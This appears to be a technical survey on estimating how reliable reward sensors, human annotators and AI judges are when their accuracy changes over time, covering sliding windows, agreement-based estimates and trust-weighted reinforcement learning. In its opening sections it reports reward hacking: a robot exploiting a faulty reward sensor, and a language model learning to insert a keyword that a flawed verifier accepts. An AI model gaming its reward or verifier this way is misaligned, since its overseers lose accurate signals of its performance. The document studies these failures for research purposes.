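# Tracking the Reliability of Feedback When It Changes Quickly

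## Feedback, reliability and regimes

Machine learning systems improve through feedback. A program that learns a game receives a score, an image classifier receives labels from human annotators, and a person deciding under uncertainty may take advice from someone better informed. A feedback source is anything that shows a learner how well it did or what the right answer is. Real sources make mistakes, and their error rate can change while the learner still relies on them, but many methods treat a source as correct, or at least as equally reliable throughout.

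Tracking reliability means estimating how likely the source's feedback is to be correct at present. The usual estimate is the fraction of the last fifty or hundred pieces of feedback that turned out to be right. This works as long as the source behaved the same way throughout that period. If the source changed halfway, the fraction averages its old and new reliability and matches neither. If the source changes back before enough new evidence has come in, the estimate can stay out of date more or less permanently.

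### Three sources whose quality changes

A reward sensor can fail under particular conditions. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions and learns to maximize the reward, a number it receives after each one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, where it receives the maximum reward. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built related faults into simulated robots. In one, a motion sensor malfunctions and gives a spurious bonus when contact forces are high and the robot is moving forward fast. In another, an optical sensor fails when the front of the body is low and the speed is high. Such a sensor is accurate most of the time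 but wrong for as long as the robot stays in the conditions that make it fail.

Annotators can become less accurate as they tire. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. They also found nine annotators in CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for small photographs of animals and vehicles, who passed the attention checks but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. The effect can be smaller, as in an experiment described in *Fatigue in radiology*, where 40 readers looked for bone fractures before and after a day of clinical work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5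 is guessing.

Fatigue effects can also be absent or reversed. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, readers of screening mammograms mostly improved with time on task, perhaps because they could look at each image for as long as they liked. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowd workers' accuracy changed very little over their whole time on a task. In *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024), by contrast, a worker's accuracy on one set of tasks can differ from the same worker's overall accuracy by more than 0.5. Some of that difference is surely luck if the sets are small. But for two workers with over 50,000 annotations each, accuracy on one set correlated moderately with accuracy on the sets soon after it, which luck alone would not produce. Fatigue should therefore be measured in the annotators at hand rather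 than assumed to be present or absent.

In *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026) had 43 volunteers predict the outcome of a lottery 170 times. Each time, the volunteers saw the odds on a pie chart and a video of an adviser whose inside information was about 80% accurate. The adviser's incentives shifted during the game, so the adviser sometimes tried to help and sometimes tried to mislead. Charlton and colleagues distinguish stochasticity (how noisy the advice is under a given strategy) from volatility (how quickly the strategy changes). This distinction is also useful for sensors and annotators. A patient observer can establish that a source is poor if it is right 60% of the time all year round, but a source that alternates between good and poor is harder to assess.

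### Reliability, noise and systematic error

Reliability is the probability that a piece of feedback from a source is correct at a given time. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) writes it as p_i(t), the probability that labeller i is correct on an example that arrives at time t. Each answer is either right or wrong, so estimating the probability takes several answers, and it may have changed by the time they have arrived.

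How much damage a reliability of 60% does depends on how the errors are distributed. Independent errors are noise, and they average out over many answers. Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes", and a source gives it with probability 0.6, independently each time. Out of a hundred answers, about sixty will be "yes", and the majority will be right about 97% of the time.

The same holds for a learner that receives a reward of 1 for work the source judges correct and 0 otherwise. If the source is right with probability p on both good and bad work, good work earns an average reward of p and bad work an average of 1 − p. The difference is 2p − 1, which is 0.8 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 0.2 for one that is right 60% of the time. The less reliable source still favors good work on average, but only a quarter as strongly.

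Systematic error does not average out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, once we know whether the work is correct, nothing else about the question or the answer affects the chance of a wrong verdict. An error is systematic if that chance depends on such features, for instance on a keyword. They trained language models on arithmetic with an automatic checker, or verifier, to which they had added errors of both kinds. Moderate random error delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy collapsed to nearly zero.

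Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one of those studies, a model scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Another model in the same study collapsed with 30% reversed, so such tolerance isn't guaranteed, but the contrast with the keyword is still large.

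A reliability figure therefore describes feedback adequately only if the errors are random within a given stretch of time. A source that is right 90% of the time but always wrong about one kind of question will consistently teach that mistake. Tired annotators can also shift from random to systematic error. For example, someone who has stopped reading and marks everything "positive" gets every negative item wrong. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators and found that two of them produced steadily longer runs of identical labels in later batches, a sign that they were labeling without paying attention.

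### What has changed, and how suddenly

The reliability of feedback can fall even when its source hasn't changed. Mazzetto and colleagues imagine a program that sorts animals into mammals and birds by checking for wings. If bats become more common, the program becomes less accurate because it classifies them as birds. Something similar can happen when the learner produces the cases being judged. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but 17% of those from a strong one.

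The source itself may also have changed, as when a labeller gets tired or a change in light affects a sensor. Or the task may have changed, so that an answer that used to be right is now wrong. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) expresses part of this in the usual notation, where a change in P(X) is a change in which inputs turn up and a change in P(y|X) is a change in the right answer for a given input.

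The learner's response should depend on the cause, even though the cause makes no difference to p(t) and the algorithm of Mazzetto and colleagues does not try to find it. Suppose a shop forecasts demand and learns from its sales records. If the till starts to record sales wrongly, the forecaster should discount the records. If customers change their habits overnight, the records are as reliable as before and the forecaster should learn from them faster. In both cases, the first sign is a jump in the disagreement between forecast and record. Mou and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the task stays fixed while the expert changes, which is reasonable for a radiologist over one working day but less so over ten years.

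The speed of the change also matters. A switch is a sudden change in reliability, from one step to the next, while drift is gradual. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives equipment failure as an example of a sudden change, and distinguishes several slower patterns as well as changes that recur. Much of the literature calls all of these "drift", but limiting the word to gradual changes is less confusing. Observations made before a switch reflect a reliability that no longer holds, whereas under drift observations become outdated gradually, so recent ones are still nearly right.

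### Regimes, windows and lag

A regime is a stretch of time over which a source's reliability stays the same. The switch rate, s, is the probability that the regime changes at a given step. With s = 0.01, a regime lasts 100 steps on average.

The simplest model of switching is the two-state Markov chain. The source is in either a good or a bad regime, and before each step it switches to the other with probability s. The chain is Markov because only the current regime affects what comes next, so a switch is equally likely however long that regime has lasted. Regimes therefore vary a lot in length. When s = 0.01, about one in ten ends within ten steps, and more than a third last longer than a hundred.

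*Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching* (Pambukyan and Nersisyan, 2026) gives examples of what researchers describe as alternating between hidden regimes, such as markets that rise and fall and animals that forage and then travel. Communications engineers use a two-state chain to model transmission lines whose errors come in bursts. The same chain is a convenient first approximation for feedback, but the reliability of a radiologist who tires through the morning and recovers over lunch does not switch at random.

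A tracker estimates reliability from a window of the m most recent observations. Their ages range from 0 to m − 1 steps, so their average age is (m − 1)/2. This average is the lag, the delay with which the estimate follows a change in the true reliability. A window of ten observations has a lag of 4.5 steps, so if reliability fell steadily by one percentage point per step, the estimate would on average be 4.5 points too high. A longer window reduces the effect of chance on the estimate, but it has a longer lag and contains a switch more often.

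For a chain that switches regimes at the same rate s in both directions, a window of m observations contains no switch with probability (1 − s)^(m − 1), because the regime must stay the same across all m − 1 gaps between observations. For ten observations, this probability is 91% when s = 0.01 and 39% when s = 0.1, so at the higher rate most windows contain at least one switch.

### Ten observations by hand

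Take a source that is right 90% of the time in its good regime and 60% of the time in its bad one, with switches equally likely in both directions. In the long run it spends half its time in each regime and is right 75% of the time, a figure that is not its true reliability at any step. Assume for now that somebody can check every piece of feedback afterwards, and write 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Ten checks in a row might look like this:

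| Regime during the ten steps | Checks, oldest first | Correct | True reliability now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Bad throughout | 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Good, then bad after five | 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Bad, then good after five | 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 8 | 0.9 |

A natural rule is to call the source good if at least eight of the ten are correct, since the midpoint between the two regimes is 7.5. When there is no switch, this rule correctly identifies a good source 93% of the time and a bad source 83% of the time.

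With a switch in the middle, the expected count is 4.5 + 3 = 7.5, exactly at the threshold. The rule still classifies the source as good 52% of the time if it has just gone from good to bad, and as bad 48% of the time if it has just gone from bad to good. The average error rate over the two directions is one half, the same as random guessing.

The order of the checks gives a little more information than the error count. Both errors fall in the second half of the third row and in the first half of the fourth. But two errors in five checks are not rare for a bad source, and a good source makes that many about one time in fourteen, so a careful observer would hesitate over either row. Five more observations would help, as long as the source does not switch again in the meantime.

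Anyone who wants to build a tracker for such a source, or to judge one, has these questions to answer:

1. How can we find out whether feedback was correct, by checking some of it or by comparing several sources?
2. If neither is possible, do the learner's own training signals contain any evidence?
3. How many observations should a fixed window hold?
4. Do regimes last long enough for any method to tell them apart?
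5. How should the window adjust if nobody knows the switch rate?
6. Is it worth modelling the switching itself, including the return of earlier regimes?
7. How much should a learner change its mind on the strength of feedback that may or may not be reliable at the moment?
8. At which switch rates should we test the tracker, and against what?

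## Measuring reliability from checks and from agreement between sources

The ten-step example assumed that somebody checked every piece of feedback, which gave the observer a row of ones and zeros to count. In practice, the observer has to obtain such a record first. One way is to check some of the feedback against known answers. If nobody knows the answers, the observer can compare several sources and infer each one's accuracy from their agreement. This takes little extra work when the sources already answer the same questions, but it relies on assumptions that the observer cannot confirm from the answers alone.

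### Checking against known answers

If the reliability p stays the same over n checks, the fraction correct has a standard error (its typical distance from p) of √(p(1 − p)/n).

| True reliability | Standard error, 20 checks | Standard error, 200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| 0.6 | 0.110 | 0.035 |

Ten times as many checks make the reliability estimate only about three times as precise. Twenty checks are usually enough to tell a source with reliability 0.9 from one with reliability 0.6, though the less reliable source still gets 15 or more of them right about one time in eight. With 200 checks, it almost never reaches 75%. But 200 checks take ten times as long to collect, and longer still if somebody checks only a fraction of the feedback, so the source's reliability may well have switched in the meantime.

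Uncertainty about reliability also matters when choosing between sources. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) estimates the reliability of crowd workers from control questions with known answers, and its selection rule lowers the scores of workers whose reliability is still uncertain.

Sparse checks can miss a short period of poor labeling. Each CIFAR-10H annotator labeled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. Mou and colleagues describe an annotator whose accuracy dropped to about 0.15 for some twenty images halfway through and then recovered. This annotator passed nine of the ten checks. A lapse of twenty images contains one check on average, so the record looks like that of a careful worker who made one mistake.

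If the observer keeps asking the same questions, a change in the score must come from the source, but the score may stop reflecting the cases that the source now handles. *PromptOps* (2026) describes this problem for language models that developers use as judges to score other models' output, when users begin to send different cases.

Fresh questions catch this kind of change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people review about 300 of the judge's cases each week, oversampling new catalog items. Because the sample favors new items, the observer has to reweight it to estimate reliability across the whole stream. The reviewers also disagree with one another, so the system compares the judge with individual reviewers rather than with a perfect score.

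### A judge that changes without notice

A company that provides a judge can replace the model behind it. If a product's scores then fall, its developers cannot tell from the scores alone whether the product got worse or the judge became stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this with anchors, a fixed set of human-rated items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The product does not affect the anchors, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings points to a change in the judge.

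Li's monitor in effect bets repeatedly that the gap has shifted. If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average, so a large accumulated gain is evidence of a change. The alarm threshold is high enough that at most 10% of streams with a stable judge trigger a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

Li tested the monitor on streams of 1,200 items in which the judge changed after 300. One test used a real change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for 60 streams of rated assistant responses.

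| Anchors | Share of items that were anchors | Runs that detected the change | Median delay, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 20 | 7% | 660 |
| 150 | 1 in 8 | 62% | 652 |
| 200 | 1 in 5 | 100% | 498 |

On a second collection, of text summaries, the monitor detected the change in 83% of runs with the largest anchor budget. It detected larger changes much faster. After a simulated drop of 0.25, close to the gap of 0.3 between our two regimes, the median delay was 120 items, or about 24 anchor scores.

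Li also tried what he calls the industry default, a statistical test that compares a rolling window with the baseline after every new observation. Its nominal false-alarm rate of 5% holds for a single test. Because the test ran at every step, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

These results are encouraging for a judge that changes once and stays changed. The streams left 900 items in which to detect the change. If the judge switched back after a hundred items, a delay of 498 would be useless, and even the delay of 120 would often be too long.

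### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Suppose now that nobody knows the right answers, but several sources answer the same yes-or-no questions. If "yes" is +1 and "no" is −1, the product of two sources' answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Let C_ij be the average of this product for sources i and j. It equals the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.

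Let p_i and p_j be the two accuracies, and assume that each source is equally likely to be right whether the answer is "yes" or "no". Assume also that the errors are independent, so that a mistake by one source does not make a mistake by the other more likely. The sources agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

They disagree when exactly one is right:

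P(disagree) = p_i(1 − p_j) + (1 − p_i)p_j

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 4p_i p_j − 2p_i − 2p_j + 1, which factorizes:

C_ij = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

Each factor is the quantity 2p − 1 from the introduction, which is 0.8 in the good regime and 0.2 in the bad one. We call it the source's edge because it is zero for a source that guesses at random.

Two sources are not enough to recover the accuracies. If C_12 is 0.16, the accuracies could be 0.9 and 0.6, or they could both be 0.7. A third source settles the matter, because three pairs give three equations for three unknowns. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, solve them for the edge of source k:

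(2p_k − 1)² = C_ik C_jk / C_ij

The edges of i and j cancel, and only the edge of k remains.

Suppose three sources have accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The first two agree on 82% of questions, so C_12 = 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Each of them agrees with the third on 58%, so C_13 = C_23 = 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. For the third source, the formula gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.04. The square root is its edge, 0.2, so its accuracy is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. For the first source, the formula gives 0.64 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.64, so its edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.9.

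A tracker has to estimate the agreement rates from the questions in its window. With 200 questions, the standard error of the weak source's accuracy is roughly 0.04, almost as low as with 200 checks, because the formula compares that source with two good ones. For each good source, the standard error is roughly 0.08, compared with 0.02 for checks, because one of the two sources it is compared with is the weak one, whose answers are close to guesses.

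Mazzetto and colleagues estimate the sources' accuracies from their agreement in a recent window and use the data to choose the window's length. We return to this method when discussing unknown switch rates.

### Why sources near chance take so long to assess

Mazzetto and colleagues rely on a bound on how much errors in the agreement figures affect the estimated accuracies. If there are at least three sources, each with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + τ, and every estimate of C_ij is within ε of the true value, then every accuracy can be estimated to within (5/2)ε/τ².

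If all the sources are right at least 90% of the time, τ is 0.4 and the bound is about 16ε. If one of them may be right only 60% of the time, τ is 0.1 and the bound is 250ε, sixteen times as large. Because ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, the second case needs 256 times as many questions for the same guarantee.

The τ² comes from dividing by C_ij, which is the product of two edges. Each edge may be as small as 2τ, so C_ij may be as small as 4τ². Two sources that are right 60% of the time have C_ij = 0.04, so they agree on 52% of questions, compared with 50% for two coin flips. A true value of 0.04 lies two standard errors above zero only after about 2,500 questions. At a switch rate of 0.01, the sources would go through about 25 regimes in that time.

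The bound describes the worst case, and a weak source among good ones is much easier to assess, as the example showed. But Bonald and Combes prove that no method can avoid the difficulty entirely. For each source, they take the best pair of other sources to compare it with and compute the geometric mean of that pair's two edges. The smallest of these means is a, and the number of questions any method needs grows with the inverse fourth power of a. The number also grows when sources skip questions. If each source answers a random half of the questions, any two sources overlap on only a quarter of them, and the required number quadruples.

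So agreement works worst when most of the sources turn bad together, which is when a learner most needs the estimate.

### When all the sources mislead together

The formula gives the square of the edge, so it does not show whether the edge is positive or negative. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 produce exactly the same agreement rates as accuracies of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The sources in the second set are mostly wrong, but they are wrong together as often as those in the first set are right together. A longer window does not help, because both sets of accuracies predict the same pattern of agreement.

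These methods therefore need an assumption about the sources. Bonald and Combes assume that the average edge is positive, and Mazzetto and colleagues assume that every source is better than chance. If only one of three good sources becomes misleading, the change shows up as disagreement with the other two. If the reliability of all three falls from 0.9 to 0.2 at once, the tracker's estimate is 0.8. This could happen when several advisers have the same incentives and those incentives change.

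Checking sources against a few known answers resolves the ambiguity. A source that is right 90% of the time has a 97% chance of getting at least two of three checks right, while one that is right 10% of the time has only a 3% chance.

A consistently misleading source is informative if we know that it misleads. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) simulated trainers who told a program whether its moves in a small Pac-Man game were right. The program estimated each trainer's accuracy using what it had learned from the game's rewards. A trainer who was right 20% of the time then helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time, because the program could reverse the advice. When the program instead assumed that every trainer was 80% accurate, it performed much worse.

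### When sources share their mistakes

The derivation of C_ij also assumed independent errors. Three sources that copy one another always agree, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 100%, regardless of their true accuracy.

Even a modest dependence between sources distorts the estimate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. If three equally accurate sources with an edge of e have this correlation, the agreement figure rises from e² to e² + 0.21(1 − e²). For sources that are right 60% of the time, the figure rises from 0.04 to 0.24, and the formula gives an accuracy of 75%. For sources that are right 90% of the time, the formula gives 92%. The bad regime therefore looks much better than it is, and the estimated gap between the regimes is about 18 percentage points instead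 of 30.

Repeated answers from the same judge are not independent sources, because their errors are correlated. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes over repeated answers from one model and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. On one test set, predictions of the votes' accuracy that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points. A formula that allowed for the correlation was off by 0.8 points.

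Using different models helps less than one might hope. Yang and colleagues found that mixed groups also did worse than independent judges would, and Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

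Shared errors can also make checks unreliable if the "known" answers come from another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company as the judge. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and shared errors.

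Agreement between human annotators can change for reasons that are hard to separate. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three annotators labeled tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, in seven batches of about 500. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what random answers would give. It was 98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other and 65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart.

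This looks like falling reliability, and the longer runs of identical labels suggest the same. But most of the disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and some of those tweets may have no single right answer. Careless labeling can also raise agreement, since two annotators who both mark everything "neutral" agree perfectly.

### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

Even a perfect check is of limited use if its result arrives late. If each result arrives 50 steps after the feedback it concerns, the lag of a ten-observation window rises from 4.5 to 54.5 steps, and no window can bring the lag below 50.

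The problem is harder when the learner sees outcomes only for the sources it uses. Mou and colleagues study a system that either classifies a case itself or defers to a human expert. The system learns whether the expert was right only on the cases it defers, and between deferrals it keeps the last result it saw. If the expert performs badly for a while, the system stops deferring, so it can't detect when the expert has recovered.

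In experiments by Mou and colleagues, a system classified photographs together with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three CIFAR-10H annotators. Removing all feedback on the expert lowered the system's accuracy by only 0.36 percentage points at most. But the expert's accuracy changed in the same way during training and testing, so the system could learn in advance when to expect a decline. When the experiments included an unexpected temporary drop in the expert's accuracy, feedback raised the system's accuracy by up to 0.58 points.

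A source that switches at random has no such timetable. Suppose our example source is certainly bad when the learner abandons it, and the switch rate is 0.01. A hundred steps later, it is good again with probability 43%, and the best guess at its reliability is 0.73. A tracker that keeps its last estimate will report 0.6 indefinitely.

Mou and colleagues suggest that the system should sometimes act on the expert's answer just to gather feedback, even when its own answer would probably be better. When a source is easy to consult, the system can instead check the source's answer without acting on it. This keeps the statistics current without making the system's decisions worse.

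## Measuring reliability from the learner's own training signals

A robot with a single reward sensor has no second source to compare it with, and often nobody checks its rewards. The robot's behaviour during training may still give some evidence of how reliable those rewards are. Successive updates should mostly push the robot in the same direction if the feedback is sound, while erratic feedback may keep changing what it does in the same situation.

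Zhipeng Zhang of the China Mobile Research Institute and several co-authors turned this idea into two designs in January 2026. Both use quantities the learner can compute itself, so they need no known answers. But they assume that bad feedback disturbs the learning process, which is more plausible for random errors than for consistent ones. The main objection to this assumption comes from Zhang's later work.

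### From training behaviour to a trust weight

*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a design called Monitor-Trust-Regulator to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that changes an agent's policy in small steps. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A state is the agent's current situation, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints.

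The monitor computes three descriptors over the last 50 updates:

- Policy drift is how much the action probabilities change from one update to the next.
- Action consensus is how consistently the policy prefers the same action.
- Entropy variance is how much the policy's uncertainty fluctuates. Entropy is low when the policy concentrates on a few actions and high when it spreads its probability widely.

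The trust estimator then uses these descriptors to sort experiences into a stable and an unstable cluster. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, which assumes that the data come from two bell-shaped distributions and estimates the centre, spread and size of each. The trust weight of an experience with descriptors d is the probability that it belongs to the stable cluster:

w = q f_stable(d) / (q f_stable(d) + (1 − q) f_unstable(d))

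Here q is the share of experiences in the stable cluster, and each f is the height of its own cluster's bell curve at d. Zhang and colleagues refit the model every 1,000 environment steps, where one step is one action by the robot.

Suppose policy drift is the only descriptor and the two clusters are equally large, with centres at 0.01 and 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01 each. An experience with a drift of 0.015 then gets a weight of 0.73, one with 0.02 gets 0.5, and one with 0.035 gets 0.05.

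The regulator multiplies the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, by this weight. In a simple gradient update, the learner's parameters θ change as follows:

θ_new = θ_old − η w ∇L

The learning rate η sets the step size, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. With a weight of 0.73, the update is 73% of its unweighted size. The learner still learns a little from doubtful experiences, and their weight can rise again later.

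PPO also trains a value function, which predicts future reward. Weighting its loss as well made training unstable, so Zhang and colleagues weight only the policy's loss. The value function therefore still learns from corrupted rewards at full weight.

This calculation does not show that the stable cluster contains the correct feedback. Fitting a two-part mixture will also usually produce two clusters when all the feedback is equally good, because some states are harder to learn than others.

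### Results with corrupted rewards

The main tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns rewards for running forward. Zhang and colleagues trained each version for 300,000 steps with five random seeds. In one test, they gave each reward a 0.3 probability of being replaced with a random value from the range seen in clean training. In another, they used the same probability but replaced rewards only when the robot's state fell in a predefined region.

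| Rewards at risk | Method | Mean return | Standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Plain PPO | 804.6 | 136.6 | 383.1 |
| All | Trust from policy drift | 836.5 | 77.6 | 710.7 |
| All | Trust from policy drift and entropy variance | 854.4 | 103.3 | 633.5 |
| Only in one region | Plain PPO | 1054.0 | 181.6 | not given |
| Only in one region | With trust weights | 1914.3 | 158.4 | not given |

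When all rewards were at risk, the best average gain was 49.8 points, or 6%. If the standard deviations describe variation between the five runs, the standard error of this difference is √((136.6² + 103.3²)/5), or about 77 points, so the gain could easily be luck. The worst case improved by much more, from 383.1 to 633.5, but a minimum over so few runs depends heavily on a single bad run. Policy drift alone gave an even better worst case, and there are no separate figures for action consensus.

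This kind of corruption is also fairly mild. If the replacement values average c, a true reward of r becomes 0.7r + 0.3c on average. Every HalfCheetah episode has the same length, so adding the constant 0.3c doesn't favour any behaviour, and scaling the true reward by 0.7 leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. Plain PPO can average out the remaining noise with enough data. The errors also affect all states alike, so a state's descriptors help little in identifying which rewards were false.

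Corruption in one region is a harder test because it pulls the rewards there towards c and leaves the others unchanged. The learner then consistently misestimates how that region compares with the rest, as happens with the robot sensors that fail only in certain postures. In this test, the trust weights raised the return by 82%, about eight standard errors by the same calculation.

That result is promising, though it comes from one robot. Testing PPO with every update shrunk by the same average amount, regardless of the state, would also help separate the benefit of recognizing bad feedback from that of learning more cautiously. Zhang and colleagues also report improvements on a walking robot and an object-pushing task, but give no figures.

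### How quickly the trust weight can change

To test whether trust follows a change in reliability, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on HalfCheetah with clean rewards for the first 30% of the run, corrupted rewards until 70%, and clean rewards after that. Average trust fell during the corrupted phase, levelled off, and recovered gradually afterwards. When they instead added unbiased noise to the rewards, trust settled at a moderate to high level.

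A further test reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training. Trust was low at first and rose once the true rewards returned. This result is harder to interpret because a new policy changes quickly whatever the feedback. A comparison with a run that used the true rewards throughout would show how much of the low early trust was due to the reversal.

The phased test contains only two switches. If it ran for 300,000 steps like the others, the corrupted phase lasted 120,000 steps. The test therefore shows that trust can fall and recover when phases are very long, but it is weak evidence about rapid switching.

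How fast the trust weight could follow a switch depends on the length of the window. Zhang and colleagues give this length in updates but don't state how many environment steps an update covers. With common PPO settings, the agent collects 2,048 steps of experience and then makes ten passes through them in batches of 64, which gives 320 gradient steps. An "update" could mean this whole round or one gradient step.

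| Meaning of "update" | Environment steps per update | Window of 50 updates | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A round of data collection and training | 2,048 | 102,400 steps | about 50,000 steps |
| One gradient step | 6.4 on average | 320 steps | about 157 steps |

The two readings differ by a factor of 320. Under the longer one, the window covers a third of the training run, and about half of the refits would happen without any new update since the previous refit.

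Even on the shorter reading, the design recomputes its trust weights only every 1,000 steps. If our example source gave a reward at every step and had a switch rate of 0.01, it would change regime about ten times in that interval, so the weights could at best reflect the source's average reliability.

Refitting more often helps only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues report that very frequent refits made trust noisy and training unstable, while infrequent refits made trust too slow to adapt. They found that an intermediate interval worked best, but they give no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear how wide the useful range is. Choosing a window's length involves the same tradeoff between noise and lag, and in that case the best compromise can be calculated.

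### Trust from value-prediction errors

Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, use a single signal based on the value function V. After each step, the agent can compare its prediction with what happened:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The difference δ is the temporal-difference error. The design compares the variance of recent errors with the moving average of that variance. If the variance is below the average, trust rises by a fixed amount. Otherwise trust falls by a larger fixed amount. The trust level scales the learning rate.

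Our example source shows why variance might be informative. If good work earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). A switch from the good regime to the bad one would nearly triple this variance, from 0.09 to 0.24. But the variance is also 0.09 when p is 0.1, so it can't distinguish a source that rejects 90% of good work from one that accepts 90% of it. Inferring reliability from agreement has the same ambiguity.

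The moving average adds two difficulties. If a source stays bad, the average catches up with the higher variance, and the bad regime no longer looks unusual. If nothing changes, the variance is above its average roughly half the time, and trust declines because each fall is larger than each rise. With falls twice as large as rises, the variance has to be below its average two-thirds of the time for trust to hold steady. The variance may be below its average that often while the agent's predictions are improving, but better predictions don't necessarily mean that the rewards are reliable.

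Zhang, Su and Li trained one PPO agent and saved 23 checkpoints at which it performed well. From each checkpoint, they continued training with and without the trust mechanism while disturbing the agent's advantage estimates, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. They reversed the sign of each estimate with a given probability, then resumed normal training.

The trust mechanism gave a higher final return at 13 of the 23 checkpoints and a more efficient recovery at 12. If the two methods were equally good, the trust mechanism would still have a 34% chance of doing better at 13 or more checkpoints. That chance falls below 5% only at 16 or more. These figures assume that the checkpoints are independent, but they all came from the same training run. The results are compatible with either a modest benefit or none.

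Recovery looked better after moderate collapses, where the mechanism won in 6 of 8 cases, than after mild ones (4 of 11) or severe ones (2 of 4). If wins and losses were equally likely, six or more wins in eight cases would happen about 14% of the time, and a result that strong in at least one of three groups would be more likely still.

It is also unclear which signal produced these results. The method section defines trust by the variance of δ, but the mechanism analysis describes a rule that cuts the learning rate by 15% when the return drops by more than a threshold from one update to the next.

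The difference matters when the rewards themselves may be wrong. In this experiment, the disturbance affected only the advantage estimates, so the environment's rewards remained accurate and a falling return meant that performance had worsened. With a faulty sensor, the recorded return could rise while the robot's actual performance got worse. The variance of δ also depends partly on the feedback, because δ contains the reward.

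### Stable training on wrong feedback

Both designs treat unstable learning as a sign of unreliable feedback. Zhang (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, shows that the reverse inference fails: learning can be perfectly stable while the feedback is wrong. The argument needs only a simple model in which a constant error b enters every update:

θ_new = θ_old − η(∇L + b)

If the loss is well behaved with a single minimum and the learning rate is suitable, this process converges to the point where ∇L = −b rather than to the minimum, where ∇L = 0.

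Suppose the correct value of θ is 5 and the loss is (θ − 5)²/2, so the gradient is θ − 5. With b = −2, the learner converges to 7. If η is 0.1, the remaining distance shrinks by 10% per step, as it would without the error. A learner with this error that starts at 2 therefore makes the same sequence of updates as an error-free learner that starts at 0 and converges to 5. No statistic computed from the updates alone, including drift, can distinguish the two learners.

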